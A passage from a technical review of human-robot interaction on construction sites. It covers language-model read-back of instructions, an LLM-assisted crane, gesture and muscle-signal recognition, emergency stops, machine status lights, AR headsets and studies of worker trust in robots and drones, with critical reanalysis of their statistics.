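The researchers also asked the workers to give wrong instructions on purpose. GPT-4 flagged 51 of the 55.

| Deliberate mistake | Instructions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Panel and stud do not match | 34 | 33 |
| Panel or stud does not exist | 4 | 4 |
| Panel or stud already in use | 7 | 4 |
| Information incomplete | 10 | 10 |

The model did worst with panels and studs already in use. In one case, it accepted a panel for a stud that already had one. An ordinary program could check for this using a record of finished work, which the 2023 system already kept, rather than relying on a language model to track it.

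When GPT-4 missed a mistake, it still asked the worker to confirm the instruction, so the worker had a chance to catch it. But the experiment cannot show how well that safeguard works, because the workers had made the mistakes on purpose. The researchers did not measure the important figure, which is how often people approve a wrong read-back after an honest slip (the "rate when wrong" from the start of this report). They also did not compare the interface with a version that had no read-back.

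In an experiment by Ye and others, people reported more trust and less mental load with a ChatGPT-based robot assistant than with fixed commands. Higher trust could make people check a read-back less carefully, and a fluent reply may sound right even when it contains the wrong panel number.

### A language model on a full-size crane

Researchers at the University of British Columbia have tested a language model on a real crane. *Large language model and reinforcement learning based autonomous construction and progress updates* (Xiao, Lin and Yang, 2026) describes a converted mobile crane that stacked 2,400-kilogram concrete blocks into a retaining wall. One AI model planned the load's path, and conventional control software moved the crane's joints to follow it.

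The language model, ChatGPT 5, wrote progress reports and helped decide when the crane should pause. It did not take instructions from workers or steer the crane. Image software first outlined the block, the obstacles and any people, and set a warning if it found a person anywhere in the picture. ChatGPT 5 then checked where the person was and could cancel the warning if they were outside the construction area or far enough from the crane. Otherwise, the crane paused until the person had left.

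This second check could reduce needless stops and so ease the false-alarm problem described in the previous section. But an error by the language model can also cancel a correct warning. Xiao and colleagues do not report how often the system missed a person or stopped without reason. The crane took about two to three seconds to stop after someone appeared in the construction area. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second would cover roughly three to four metres in that time.

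About six of the 35 lifts failed because the block ended up one to three centimetres out of place. The researchers say a person could help guide such a block into position. That person would have to stand near the wall, where the crane is supposed to pause for people, so the crew would need a safe way to tell the crane that the helper is meant to be there.

Professional crane operators watched the automated lifts and could intervene at any time, which provided a way to stop a lift without relying on ChatGPT 5. The experiments therefore show that the system can work under supervision, but not how alert an operator would stay over months of uneventful lifts.

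### Recognising gestures and movements

A camera system usually reduces a gesture to measurements before classifying it. In Halder, Afsari and Shojaei (2023), *Natural Interaction Modalities for Human-CPS Interaction in Construction Progress Monitoring*, software finds 21 points on a hand and records three coordinates for each. A classifier compares these 63 numbers with those from known gestures and picks the best match.

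The system distinguished 15 gestures with 99.69% accuracy. However, the training and test images came from the same videos of a researcher's hand, recorded at 25 frames a second, so many test images must have been almost identical to training images. The accuracy figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the system would work with other people's hands.

The researchers then asked 32 people with a construction background to inspect a virtual building model and mark which jobs were complete. Participants marked 66.1% correctly with gestures and 88.0% with voice commands, even though the gesture recogniser had been more accurate in the laboratory test, where the voice system recognised only 50 of 57 recorded commands. Halder and colleagues suggest that participants did better with voice because they were more used to voice assistants. The gesture system may also have been worse at recognising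 unfamiliar hands, but the study does not report how often it misread participants' gestures.

An earlier construction study by Wang and Zhu, which Halder and colleagues cite, reached 93.3% for 11 gestures. Its training data covered seven backgrounds, so this lower figure may be a better guide to performance on a building site.

#### Muscle signals

Muscles produce small electrical signals when they contract. Surface electromyography records these signals through electrodes on the skin, and a classifier can learn which patterns go with which movements. Gajjala Chenchu, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared this method with video in *Signals vs. Videos*. Three people lifted, carried, held and mounted drywall panels, four times each, with electrodes on the upper arm, shoulder and forearm, while a smartphone filmed them.

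The researchers labelled the first second of each activity as the intention to do it and the rest as the activity itself. With four activities, that made eight categories. The muscle-signal model classified 86.82% of test samples correctly and the video model 94.05%. The muscle-signal model took about 0.04 seconds to process a sample and the video model about 0.15 seconds.

The difference in response time would be larger in practice, because each model needs a sample of movement before it can start processing. A muscle sample covered 0.2 seconds and a video sample 0.5 seconds. With processing time added, the total is about 0.24 seconds for muscle signals and 0.65 seconds for video. The difference could matter when a robot has to get out of the way.

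As with the hand gestures, the same people appeared in the training and test data. The researchers also cut the muscle recordings into overlapping pieces before dividing the pieces between the two sets, so some test samples probably shared data with training samples. Gajjala Chenchu and colleagues cite a larger factory study in which a muscle-signal system recognised 10 hand gestures from 11 people with about 96% accuracy.

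Some movements that a robot can recognise, such as a worker starting to lift a panel, are not instructions. The robot could reasonably slow down or make room in response, but treating the movement as permission to move a load would be risky.

#### From the laboratory to the site

Muscle signals vary between people and change with electrode position, fatigue, skin condition and weather, so a system calibrated in the morning could become less accurate as the worker sweats and tires. With cameras, the problems are that materials and machines block the view, glare and shadow alter the image, and other workers move in the background.

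Workers also make many movements that are not signals, such as scratching an ear, waving to a colleague or carrying a pipe. Laboratory tests usually include only gestures the system has learned, but on site a worker may go for hours without giving a command. As with rare hazards, even a small error rate can then produce more false commands than real ones.

Shrinah, Bahraini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Design of Human-Robot Collaboration Gestures*, review what makes gestures suitable for robots. They recommend gestures that differ clearly from each other, from task movements and from spontaneous movements. They also recommend using the same gestures for people and robots, because learning two sets can cause confusion and mistakes.

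These recommendations can conflict. OSHA's signal for raising a crane's boom is an outstretched arm with the thumb up and the fingers closed. Opening and closing the fingers changes the meaning to "raise the boom and lower the load". A distant camera could easily miss that difference, and a single frame could not show it. New gestures might be easier for a robot to recognise, but workers would have to remember which set to use with which machine. For safety-critical signals, keeping the familiar gestures and improving the recogniser seems better, because workers under pressure are likely to fall back on the signals they know.

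### One ambiguous instruction, with and without read-back

The drywall system's building data can show what happens when an instruction has two meanings. Suppose a full-size panel covers the left end of the wall, up to the middle line of stud 500103. The worker wants the next full-size panel to start on that line and says, "Hang the panel in the middle on stud 500103."

The worker uses "in the middle" to mean the middle of the stud, but the software parses the phrase as describing the panel, so it selects a 2.7-foot-wide panel from the middle pile instead of a four-foot-wide one. Because it finds no placement instruction, it defaults to the left edge of the stud.

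Without read-back, the robot fetches the narrow panel. In its planned position, the panel would overlap the one already on the wall by about 2.5 centimetres. Its other edge would only just reach stud 500105, so there would be nothing behind that edge to screw into. Collision-checking software might block the move because of the overlap, but the worker would still have to figure out why.

With read-back, the robot waits while the software restates the instruction. A worker who hears "the panel in the middle on stud 500103" will probably agree, because those were the worker's own words. If the software instead states the result of its lookup, "panel 500330, 2.7 feet wide, left edge of stud 500103", the worker can hear two mistakes and correct them before anything moves.

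Read-back works only for mistakes that show up in the restated instruction and that the worker notices.

| Problem | Can read-back reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Speech software mishears a panel number | Yes, if it repeats the number |
| Software picks the wrong meaning of a word | Yes, if it states the result and not just the original words |
| Worker asks for the wrong panel | Sometimes, if hearing the details prompts a second thought |
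| Building data are out of date | Usually not, because the restated instruction looks correct |
| Robot grips the wrong panel | No, because this happens after approval |
| Someone walks into the robot's path | No, because this can happen after approval |

#### When read-back is worth the time

Suppose it takes 10 seconds for a robot to read back an instruction and the worker to answer. At 100 instructions a day, that adds about 17 minutes. If a misunderstood instruction takes five minutes to correct, read-back saves time overall when it catches a mistake in more than one instruction in 30.

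Read-back would take 10 seconds per instruction and save at most two on average at the error rate in the typed drywall test (one in 158). It could save about 37 seconds at the error rate of Halder and colleagues' voice system (seven in 57). So for routine work, read-back saves time overall only if recognition is fairly poor. Where a wrong movement could injure someone, read-back can be justified even if mistakes are very rare and it takes more time than it saves.

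Read-back also becomes less effective when mistakes are rare. At one error in 158, a worker would hear about 157 correct read-backs for each wrong one and could easily start to approve them without listening. The radiologists who followed bad suggestions after a run of good ones made a similar mistake. Designers could limit the problem by reserving read-back for heavy loads, unusual movements and unclear instructions. They could also have the worker state a critical detail, such as the panel's width, instead of just saying yes.

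The Global Wind Organisation's standard for lifting work on wind turbines requires crane operators to confirm commands unless doing so increases the danger. It also allows continuous signals, but the operator must stop immediately if they are no longer received. A robot could work the same way during fine positioning, moving only while the worker holds down a button and stopping if the worker lets go, falls or loses the connection.

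### Why stop needs its own path

A stop command that goes through the same software as other commands can fail in the same ways. Halder and colleagues' voice system records sound in three-second clips and takes another 0.58 seconds to recognise a command, so someone who shouted at the start of a clip would wait about 3.6 seconds for a response. A load moving at half a metre per second would travel 1.8 metres in that time. This delay is acceptable for their system, which only controls a building model on a screen, but would be dangerous on a crane.

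Vocabulary is another difficulty. The Construction Plant-hire Association's emergency command is "stop now", while the British government's *Annex 8 minimum requirements for verbal communication* gives "danger". A frightened person may instead scream or shout a name. A human operator can respond to that, but a program that matches speech to a list of commands may ignore it.

Some systems also check who is speaking. The 2023 drywall paper mentions an earlier robotic gripper for scaffolding that combined voice identification with commands such as "stop", "grip" and "release". Identification makes sense for "release", because a passer-by should not be able to make the gripper drop a scaffold tube, but requiring it for "stop" would defeat the rule that anyone may stop a crane.

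A separate stop path avoids these problems. It can be a button on the machine or a portable radio control that directly halts movement and holds the load. It does not need to identify a voice, interpret a sentence or wait for a language model, and it works for someone who speaks another language. The machine should also stop if the radio link is lost, just as a crane operator stops when the radio goes silent.

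British tower cranes are a partial model for emergency calls to construction robots. On sites where cranes could collide, the Construction Plant-hire Association recommends a separate "crash" radio in each cab, on its own channel, so that ordinary radio traffic cannot block an emergency call. Only the crane operators and the person in charge of lifting have access to this radio, so other workers on site cannot use it to stop a crane.

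Spoken and gestured stop commands are still worth adding to stop buttons, because a bystander may be too far away to press one. Designers can set the recogniser to react to anything that resembles a stop command, but if the machine halts too often, the crew may look for ways to turn the recogniser off.

The operator of an ordinary crane must stop when a bystander waves both arms. If a robot has no operator, its owner has to replace that protection with stop controls that people nearby can reach and visitors can use without training.

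## Distance, movement, lights and headset displays as signals from machines

Operators also send signals to the people around them. Someone who has to walk past a manned excavator can catch the driver's eye and wait for a nod or a wave, which shows that the driver has seen them and will keep the machine still. Some site rules require such a signal. In *Exclusion zones*, South Australia's Department for Infrastructure and Transport tells contractors that nobody may enter the exclusion zone around a machine without "a positive signal from the operator", who must also disengage the machine. The same alert describes a worker who was seriously injured by an excavator boom because of a faulty control lever, which a nod would not have revealed.

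When the cab is empty, as in the excavators Oitzman described, people nearby have to work out from the machine itself whether it has detected them and what it will do next.

### Implicit and explicit signals

A machine's speed, distance and path are implicit signals that it produces by working, and people have to interpret them. Lights, sounds, screens and projections on the ground are explicit signals that designers add to convey a message.

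Implicit signals can't contradict what the machine is doing, but they reveal little about its next movement. A stopped excavator may have detected someone, or it may be waiting for a truck and about to swing. An explicit signal can indicate a movement before it starts, but people have to notice and understand it, and it can be wrong.

Construction workers seem to prefer explicit signals from robots. For *Understanding human-robot proxemic norms in construction*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024; the first author is not the Kim of the alarm studies) interviewed 71 construction practitioners who had just encountered robots on a virtual building site. Participants complained that the robots' movements were hard to predict. They favoured warning sounds and paths projected on the floor over subtle cues such as gaze, although earlier research had found that novices read social cues more easily. The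 virtual robots had no projections or warning sounds, so participants were judging signals they had not tried in the experiment.

### How much room people give a robot

Before the interviews, the participants used a keyboard to move through the virtual site on a large screen. In some rounds they played a worker and met robots 1.3 metres tall, which moved as fast as the virtual people. In others they steered a legged robot and met people. The site was either fairly quiet, with four other workers, or crowded, with nine workers doing heavy jobs.

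When passing a work zone, participants kept an average of 1.65 metres from robots and 1.49 metres from people. In narrow corridors they left 0.88 metres beside a robot and 0.71 beside a person, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). They also took longer routes around robots and let robots go first at crossings more often. At the crowded site, they came within 1.2 metres of others less often than at the quiet one.

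The study's design seriously weakens its comparison between robots and people, because participants met robots only while playing a person and met people only while steering a robot. The extra 16 centimetres may therefore reflect the character they were controlling. The program also gave a collision alert when they came too close to anyone, so they would have learned to keep clear. *How Much Distance Should Robots Keep from Other Workers at Construction Jobsites?* (2024) likewise reports that people kept a larger minimum distance from robots and in constrained spaces.

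In the interviews, several participants said they kept away from robots because they doubted that the robots could react quickly. Kim and colleagues suggest that robots should keep a generous distance at first and adjust it as workers' trust changes. That could be dangerous if trust grows only because nothing has gone wrong yet, since the robot would come closer without being any safer. A robot's tested ability to detect people and stop is a better basis for setting the distance.

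### Speed, distance and angle of approach

*Workers' Physiological/Psychological Responses during Human-Robot Collaboration in an Immersive Virtual Reality Environment* (2023) used wearable sensors to record people's bodily responses as they worked with virtual robots that moved in different ways. The robot's speed and distance affected these responses, as did how engaged people were in the work, but the direction from which the robot approached did not.

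*Analyzing Trust Dynamics in Human–Robot Collaboration through Psychophysiological Responses* (2024) describes a VR bricklaying experiment at North Dakota State University. The researchers used questionnaires and recorded heart rate variability, skin conductance and brain activity. The workspace and the level of interaction with the robot affected trust most. The effects of speed, distance and angle of approach depended on these two factors.

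These results about direction may be compatible, because an effect that occurs only in some conditions can disappear in an average. Suppose a robot approaching from behind lowers trust by one point in a cramped workspace where it hands over bricks, but makes no difference in an open workspace where it works separately. The average loss across the two workspaces is half a point, which a small experiment could miss. If people in the open workspace slightly preferred the robot to stay behind them and out of their way, the average could be close to zero.

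The direction a robot approaches from can also matter more in some places because it affects whether workers see the robot. A bricklayer facing a wall can't see a robot coming from behind, so its speed and path are useless as signals until it is very close. In an open space, the bricklayer has more chances to notice it.

Chance is another possible explanation. The bricklaying experiment examined five features of the robot and its setting and at least five measures of people's responses. Testing every pair would take at least 25 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about one would look significant even if no feature had an effect. Testing whether each effect depends on the task and workspace would add more chances of a false positive, unless the researchers corrected for them.

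Designers can't derive a safe distance directly from these results. The bricklaying study found that perceived trust rose with "proximity", which can mean either closeness or the measured distance, so the finding could support a robot path nearer to workers or farther from them. Skin conductance was the most sensitive measure, but like other body signals it does not reflect trust alone. A worker who becomes more alert when a robot speeds up may be responding sensibly, so designers should not automatically try to remove that response.

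### Status lights and exclusion zones

ISO 17757 is an international standard for autonomous earth-moving and mining machines. Its first edition, *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017), requires each machine to show its operating mode and recommends flashing green and blue lights. It also requires a way to indicate "approach mode", in which the machine will not move unless someone on board intervenes.

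| Signal | Meaning | What a person on foot still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Flashing green | A person is controlling the machine | Whether that person has seen them |
| Flashing blue | The machine is in autonomous mode | Whether it has detected them, and where it will move next |
| Approach-mode indicator | The machine will stay still unless someone on board intervenes | Whether other machines nearby will also stay still |

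Green could mislead an untrained visitor, because in traffic it means "go", while here it means only that a person is in control. The green light is there so that at least one indicator is always on, so a machine with no light showing has a fault.

Approach mode comes closest to replacing the driver's nod, because a machine in that mode resembles the disengaged machine in the South Australian rule. The blue light does not change when the machine detects someone. European law requires some machines to communicate their planned actions, and a mode light alone is not enough to do this.

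The standard recommends that autonomous machines be able to give the same audible warnings as manned machines on the site, such as horn blasts before moving. Workers can then rely on signals they already know, but they can't tell from the sound whether a machine has a driver.

The standard also defines an autonomous operating zone, where machines may run without an operator in control. A physical barrier or an electronic system controls who enters. It must be possible to stop every machine from a safe distance, and a stopped machine may move again only after an operator intervenes. The second edition, ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), keeps clauses on visual indicators, audible alarms and access to the zone. It remains current after a review in 2024.

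Built Robotics' *A Blueprint for Zero Accidents* describes a similar combination for its construction robots. Virtual and physical barriers keep the robot in and workers out, and lights and sounds that the company calls "commonsense and recognizable" alert people nearby. The machine and its wireless controls both have emergency stops. EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety at work, describes a robotic excavator with status lights, alarms and a digital boundary, which physical barriers mark because people can't see it.

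Built Robotics reports no robot-related safety incidents in more than 25,000 hours of operation. If incidents happen at random, that record is still compatible with a true rate of about one every 8,300 hours, which is about four years of full-time work by one machine. The record is also weak evidence that people understand the lights, because the barriers protect those who don't. Where there are no barriers, people nearby depend more on the machine's signals and automatic stop.

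Mines can control access more strictly than most building sites. International Mining reports that people must pass through a gate at Caterpillar's test site and be fully trained before they enter the autonomous zone. According to Caterpillar's *Cat Command for Hauling*, everyone who enters such a zone carries a device that can stop all the autonomous machines in the area. Someone who doesn't understand a machine's light signal can therefore still stop the trucks. But stopping a whole fleet is expensive, so a new worker who is only unsure may hesitate to press the button.

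Neither ISO's clause on lights nor Built Robotics' page cites a test of whether people on foot understand the signals. One test would be to show newly arrived workers the lights, both when it is safe to approach the machine and when it is not, and ask whether they would approach.

### What pedestrians learn from displays on driverless cars

Road researchers have tested displays on the outside of driverless cars. Liu, Hirayama and Watanabe (2021), in *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian–Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction*, asked 32 people to cross in front of a car in an underground car park in Japan. Mirror film hid the driver so that the car could appear to drive itself.

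Each person met the car 20 times, five times in each of four conditions. In the first, a dummy driver sat in the visible driving seat and waved the person across. In the second, the seat was empty. For the third, the researchers added a display that showed a Japanese message meaning "not moving" once the car had stopped, and blinked twice before the car left. Before the fourth, they explained and demonstrated the display.

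| Condition | Strongly agreed that the car's intention was easy to understand | Strongly agreed that its behaviour was easy to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Visible driver who waves | 59.4% | 56.3% |
| Empty seat, no display | 22.5% | 18.1% |
| Empty seat, display | 54.4% | 42.5% |
| Empty seat, display after instruction | 66.3% | 60.6% |

Participants strongly agreed that they trusted the car in 60.0% of crossings with the visible driver, 21.3% with the empty seat and 39.4% with the unexplained display. After instruction about the display, their trust no longer differed significantly from trust in the car with a driver. The researchers deliberately chose a vague message, which a pedestrian might take to mean the car had broken down. A flashing blue light is even vaguer, so workers probably need instruction even more.

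The experiment can't separate the effect of instruction from that of practice. Instruction always came last, after each person had seen the car stop safely 15 times. The car also stopped every time, so trusting it was always right. The results don't show whether instructed pedestrians would notice if the display read "not moving" while the car rolled forward.

Displays can also distract people. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a continuing debate over whether driverless cars need external displays, since a message that doesn't match the car's movement can confuse pedestrians. The paper's own system shows messages selectively, depending on whether the pedestrian and the car seem to agree on who will go first.

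To estimate this, the system calculates the acceleration that would bring a pedestrian to the crossing point at the same moment as the car. If the pedestrian is *d* metres away and walking at speed *v*, and the car will arrive in *T* seconds, the acceleration is 2(*d* − *vT*)/*T*². Someone six metres away who walks at 1.4 metres per second, with the car three seconds away, would need to accelerate at 0.4 metres per second squared. The higher this figure, the more likely the pedestrian is to let the car go first. If it is negative, the pedestrian is likely to cross first. Compared with a display that came on at a fixed distance, the selective display made crossing in VR more efficient and distracted people's gaze less, without making the interaction less safe.

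These results are hard to transfer to a building site for several reasons. A pedestrian usually needs to know only whether the car will wait, but an excavator can swing its boom while its tracks stay still. As the cab turns, a display on it may face away from the person who needs it. Labourers work near a machine for hours with their attention on another job, whereas pedestrians cross once and watch the car. Labourers also stop, bend and turn back, which would make their paths harder to predict. Dust and glare can also hide a message.

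ISO's *Road vehicles* (2025) gives guidance on external displays for cars, trucks and buses. The British Standards Institution (BSI) listing, also titled *Road vehicles*, includes ports and pits among the places where these vehicles may operate. The guidance could therefore help the designer of a driverless quarry truck, but it was not written for excavators.

The finding about instruction may be easier to apply on a building site than on a road, because a site manager can explain the lights to everyone at the gate, which a city can't do for every pedestrian. The explanation has to reach delivery drivers and subcontractors too, in languages they understand.

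### Headsets that help with the job

Workers can respond to a machine's signals only if they notice them, and an AR headset may compete for their attention. In a Colorado State University dissertation, *Exploring the Role of Human Centered Augmented Reality in Construction*, Chaudhari (2025) tested headsets that showed where to fit pipes and electrical conduits. One hundred craft workers and 219 students installed missing pieces in a full-size model of a building's services, using paper drawings or a Microsoft HoloLens 2 that overlaid a 3D model on the real panel.

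The headset helped with the job, and novices benefited most. In one analysis, the estimated number of mistakes that people corrected as they worked was 4.6 with paper, 1.5 with a simpler 3D model and 2.0 with a more detailed one. The detailed model also saved an estimated 27 seconds on a task of about four minutes, but this saving was no longer significant in an analysis that included more factors.

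#### Slower to notice a warning light

The hazard test involved only the craft workers. Ninety seconds into the task, a researcher switched on a flashing light on the panel to represent a gas leak. Workers had instructions to turn it off as soon as they saw it. Those with paper drawings turned it off significantly faster than those with either 3D model. Older workers tended to respond more slowly, though within individual groups this pattern was significant only for the detailed model.

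Some workers never turned the light off. The reported percentages correspond to the following counts.

| Format | Workers | Did not notice the light | Noticed but ignored it or forgot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 37 | 1 | 4 |
| Headset, simpler model | 21 | 2 | 2 |
| Headset, detailed model | 35 | 3 | 6 |

Thirteen of 56 headset users (23%) and five of 37 paper users (14%) left the light on, a difference that could be due to chance with so few people. The comparison of response times excluded these 18 workers, although they had the worst outcome. Because most of them wore headsets, the comparison may understate how much the headset slowed people down.

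Workers said the 3D model blocked their view, and they had to move back and forth to see all of it. The HoloLens can show graphics across only about 43 degrees horizontally. Unfamiliarity may also have contributed to the delay, since none of the workers had used an AR headset before and they got no training. The experiment can't show whether the delay would shrink after a month of use.

The test was also easier than many real situations, because the light was on the panel in front of the workers and they knew it might come on. A truck reversing behind them would be harder to see. In this experiment, the display that reduced mistakes also slowed people's response to a hazard. The simpler model may be the better compromise, because it reduced corrections at least as much as the detailed one and gave older workers less trouble. Firms could also limit headsets to areas without moving vehicles,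 or have workers take them off before walking through the site.

#### Trust in a design labelled as AI

Chaudhari also told some of the craft workers that an AI application had designed the installation, and the others that a certified human engineer had. Before and after the task, the workers rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the plans to be free of errors and free of safety hazards. The researchers had deliberately included an error, a length of conduit that led to a different metal box from the one in the plans.

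Trust that the plans were free of errors barely changed, even though workers had just come across one. Several explained that human engineers make mistakes too. Trust that the plans were safe fell by 0.59 points in the AI group and 0.34 in the human group. The dissertation concludes that only the AI group's decline was significant, but its figures for the human group are inconsistent. It reports a p-value of 0.103, but its test statistic of 2.36 would give about 0.02 for a group of 48. The planned analysis did not test whether one decline was larger than the other. The data therefore don't establish that workers lose more trust in an AI than in an engineer after the same mistake.

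Workers with better spatial skills trusted the design less from the start when it was presented as AI-made, and more when it was presented as human-made. Both groups saw the same design, so the difference doesn't show that these workers were better at judging it, though it may reflect healthy scepticism.

Some participants confused the AI that had supposedly made the design with the headset that displayed it, and the researchers often had to explain the difference. Their good experience with the headset appeared to raise their trust in the AI, even after they had seen the error. A firm that surveys workers about an AI design tool shown in a headset could likewise end up measuring how much they like the headset.

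## Bricklaying beside robots and drones that fail

Trust may spread from one machine to another, as it seemed to spread from Chaudhari's headset to the AI behind the design. A mason who has just seen a drone crash still has to decide how much to rely on the robot that lifts the blocks. A team at Purdue University, including Chang and Hasanzadeh, who also reviewed research on trust in robots, has studied this in a simulated bricklaying job where the machines sometimes fail.

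### The simulated site

In *Exploring Worker-Drone Interaction in Mixed Reality*, participants wear a VR headset and build a concrete-block wall from a scaffold. Chang, Yu and Hasanzadeh made the site convincing with a real guardrail where the virtual one appears, a fan for wind, and drones that get louder as they approach. Excavators and other workers move around in the background.

In the simulation, a robot called MULE, which also exists in real life, lifts and releases the heavy blocks. It is only partly automatic, so the participant has to spread the mortar and move MULE to the right spot for each block. Three kinds of drone fly around the scaffold. A delivery drone brings fresh mortar, a surveillance drone patrols the site and passes on design changes, and an inspection drone checks the participant's progress and safety and reports to a manager. An AI information screen announces the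 type and direction of each approaching drone.

Participants first complete a module of about seven minutes in which everything works. In another module of the same length, the researchers stage four failures: MULE does not release a block, one drone flies into the participant, another hits a co-worker, and the screen shows wrong information about an approaching drone. After each module, participants rate their trust on a five-point scale.

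### Who gets the blame for a stuck block

In *Attributing Responsibility for Performance Failure on Worker-Robot Trust in Construction Collaborative Tasks*, Chang, Ryan and colleagues (2023) put 35 engineering and construction students through both modules. Nearly half had worked in construction for more than a year. All 35 noticed that MULE had failed, but their average trust in it fell only from 4.61 to 4.47, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.131). With so few participants, the true change could plausibly range from a fall of a third of a point to a very slight rise.

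The 16 students who blamed MULE for the stuck block trusted it less afterwards, on average, while average trust did not change among the other 19, who blamed themselves. Trust in MULE also fell among students who had lost trust in both the drones and the screen, an effect the researchers call trust transfer.

| Students | Number | Average change in trust in MULE | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
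| Blamed MULE | 16 | −0.31 | 0.046 |
| Blamed themselves | 19 | 0.00 | |
| Lost trust in both the drones and the screen | 19 | −0.33 | 0.013 |
| Kept their trust in at least one of them | 16 | +0.08 | |
| Blamed themselves and lost trust in both the drones and the screen | 8 | −0.25 | 0.026 |
| Blamed themselves and kept their trust in at least one of them | 11 | +0.18 | |

The staged fault was MULE's, so the students who blamed themselves were wrong, and Chang and colleagues describe those students' continued trust as overtrust. Their mistake was understandable, because MULE also fails to release a block correctly when the user has put it in the wrong position or forgotten the mortar, and a user can't easily tell whether the fault is theirs or MULE's. A light or message that distinguished "wrong position" from "gripper fault" would have shown the students the cause, but the paper describes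 no such signal.

On a real site, a mason who blames the robot may stop and report it, but one who blames themselves will probably move it slightly and try again. A robot with a failing gripper could therefore stay in use for longer.

#### How firm are these results?

The evidence for the blame effect is weak. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which count only a difference in the expected direction and so halve the p-value. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.09 for the difference between the blame groups, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Their stated hypothesis was only that blame would affect trust, though the direction they tested is the obvious one. They also ran four tests, and none of the results meets the threshold of 0.0125 set by a standard correction for multiple tests.

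Losing trust in the robot could also have led students to blame it, rather than the reverse. The students decided for themselves whom to blame, and the researchers asked about blame only after the error module, when trust may already have changed. Telling a random half of the participants that they had put MULE in the wrong place would be a better test.

The trust-transfer result has a different problem. MULE failed in the same module as the drones and the screen, so nobody saw the other devices fail while MULE worked perfectly. Chang and colleagues tried to get round this by looking only at students who blamed themselves for the stuck block, but that left groups of eight and 11. Some students may also have rated every machine more harshly the second time.

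If trust transfer is real, it is sometimes reasonable. If a drone and a lifting robot share a manufacturer or a positioning system, a drone crash is some evidence about the robot's reliability. If they share nothing, the mason would do better to judge each separately. Workers on the scaffold will rarely know which machines share parts or software, but a supplier could tell them.

*Impacts of Physical and Informational Failures on Worker–Autonomy Trust in Future Construction*, a related study from the simulation, reports that people who noticed failures trusted the machines less, whether the failure was physical or involved wrong information. A sense of high risk also lowered trust. Unnoticed failures can leave trust too high, so it is important to know where workers are looking.

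### Too busy to watch the drones

Situation awareness means perceiving one's surroundings, understanding them and anticipating what will happen next. In *The Importance of Situational Awareness in Future Construction Work*, Chang, Borowiak and Hasanzadeh measured perception with an eye tracker in the headset. Their 36 students did the error-free module first, then one in which drones hit them and a co-worker, and finally one with time pressure. In the last module, they could earn extra money by laying 25 blocks in seven minutes, or about one every 17 seconds.

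The trust ratings in this experiment concern the drones, not MULE.

| Stage | Average trust in drones (out of 5) | Time spent looking at drones | Number of looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first module | 3.72 | – | – |
| Error-free module | 4.17 | 8.2 seconds | 26.7 |
| Error module | 3.16 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Time-pressure module | 3.96 | 2.9 seconds | 12.3 |

Trust in the drones fell by one point after the collisions, far more than trust in MULE did after the stuck block. A collision is more alarming, and a person hit by a drone has little reason to blame themselves.

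Under time pressure, the students looked at a drone about once every 34 seconds on average, compared with once every 16 seconds in the error-free module. A drone flying at 2 metres per second covers nearly 70 metres in 34 seconds, so it could arrive from well outside the work area between two looks.

Each look at a drone takes a moment away from paid work and helps only on the rare occasion when the drone is off course. A worker therefore comes to ignore the moving hazard and concentrate on the wall, which psychologists call attentional tunnelling. A worker who hasn't seen the drone can't work out where it is going, however well they understand drones. Most unseen drones pass harmlessly, so nothing prompts the worker to start looking again.

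#### Was it overtrust?

Chang and colleagues suggest that time pressure also led the students to regain trust in the faulty drones quickly, and even to overtrust them. They cite an experiment by Robinette and others, in which people relied too much on a faulty robot during an evacuation.

The researchers' data give this explanation little support. The paper describes no drone failures in the time-pressure module, so seven minutes of safe flying could explain why trust recovered. Trust did not return to the level measured after the error-free module. The researchers also don't say how much trust the drones deserved, so readers can't tell whether any rating was too high.

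Trust also did not predict how long students looked at the drones. In the last module, students who had lost trust in the drones looked at them for 2.9 seconds and the others for 2.8 seconds, a difference well within chance. The paper nevertheless concludes that lower trust led to more checking. A later paper by the group goes further, citing this experiment as evidence that schedule pressure "provoked workers' overtrust in a faulty robot".

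The drop in looking is much clearer than the overtrust, but time pressure may not be the only reason the students looked less. They did the time-pressure module last, when they had more practice and the drones were no longer new to them.

If hurried workers stop watching drones whether they trust them or not, site managers won't protect them by correcting how much they trust the drones. It would be safer to keep drones away from crews racing a deadline, or to fly only drones that can detect and avoid people. In Purdue University's *Human-Robot Teaming*, Chang warns that pressure can make workers either trust technology too much or pay it too little attention. This experiment mainly supports the warning about attention.

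### A screen that warns workers and slows them down

The information screen is meant to solve the attention problem. *AI-Driven Assistant for Worker Safety in Future Construction* (Chang, Zhou and Hasanzadeh, 2025) reports a test in which 105 students laid blocks for seven minutes with the screen and seven minutes without it, in varying order.

Students first looked at an approaching drone after an average of 7.3 seconds with the screen and 13.3 seconds without it. But they laid 28% fewer blocks with the screen, 16.1 instead of 22.2. (The paper gives these figures as blocks per minute, but the bonus target of 25 in seven minutes suggests they are totals for the session.) The students still rated the screen as useful, at 4.37 out of 5, and said they seldom looked at it when there was nothing to report. The researchers think the drones themselves were the distraction, since the screen prompted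 people to look up at them.

Looking up at a drone is worth a worker's time only if the drone matters to them. In *Exploring Worker-Drone Interaction in Mixed Reality*, Chang and colleagues found that students felt they paid too much attention to the inspection drone, which only shared their space. They watched the delivery drone on purpose because they had to take a bucket from it. Messages from drones also take effort, and according to *Mental workload in worker-drone communication in future construction*, decoding and answering them frustrated and confused participants.

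Some students in the screen experiment, however, didn't look at a drone at all once the screen had announced it, more often when it was the inspection drone. Not looking saves time when the screen is right, but in the error module of the earlier study the screen gave the wrong direction. Chang et al. describe no wrong messages in their experiment, so it is unclear how many users would have caught one. The high usefulness rating can't settle this, because careful and careless users alike would give it to a screen that had always been right.

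A crew on piece rates would also have a strong reason to switch off a screen that cut their output by a quarter. They might therefore work without it when time pressure made it most useful.

### Predicting trust from brain, skin and heart

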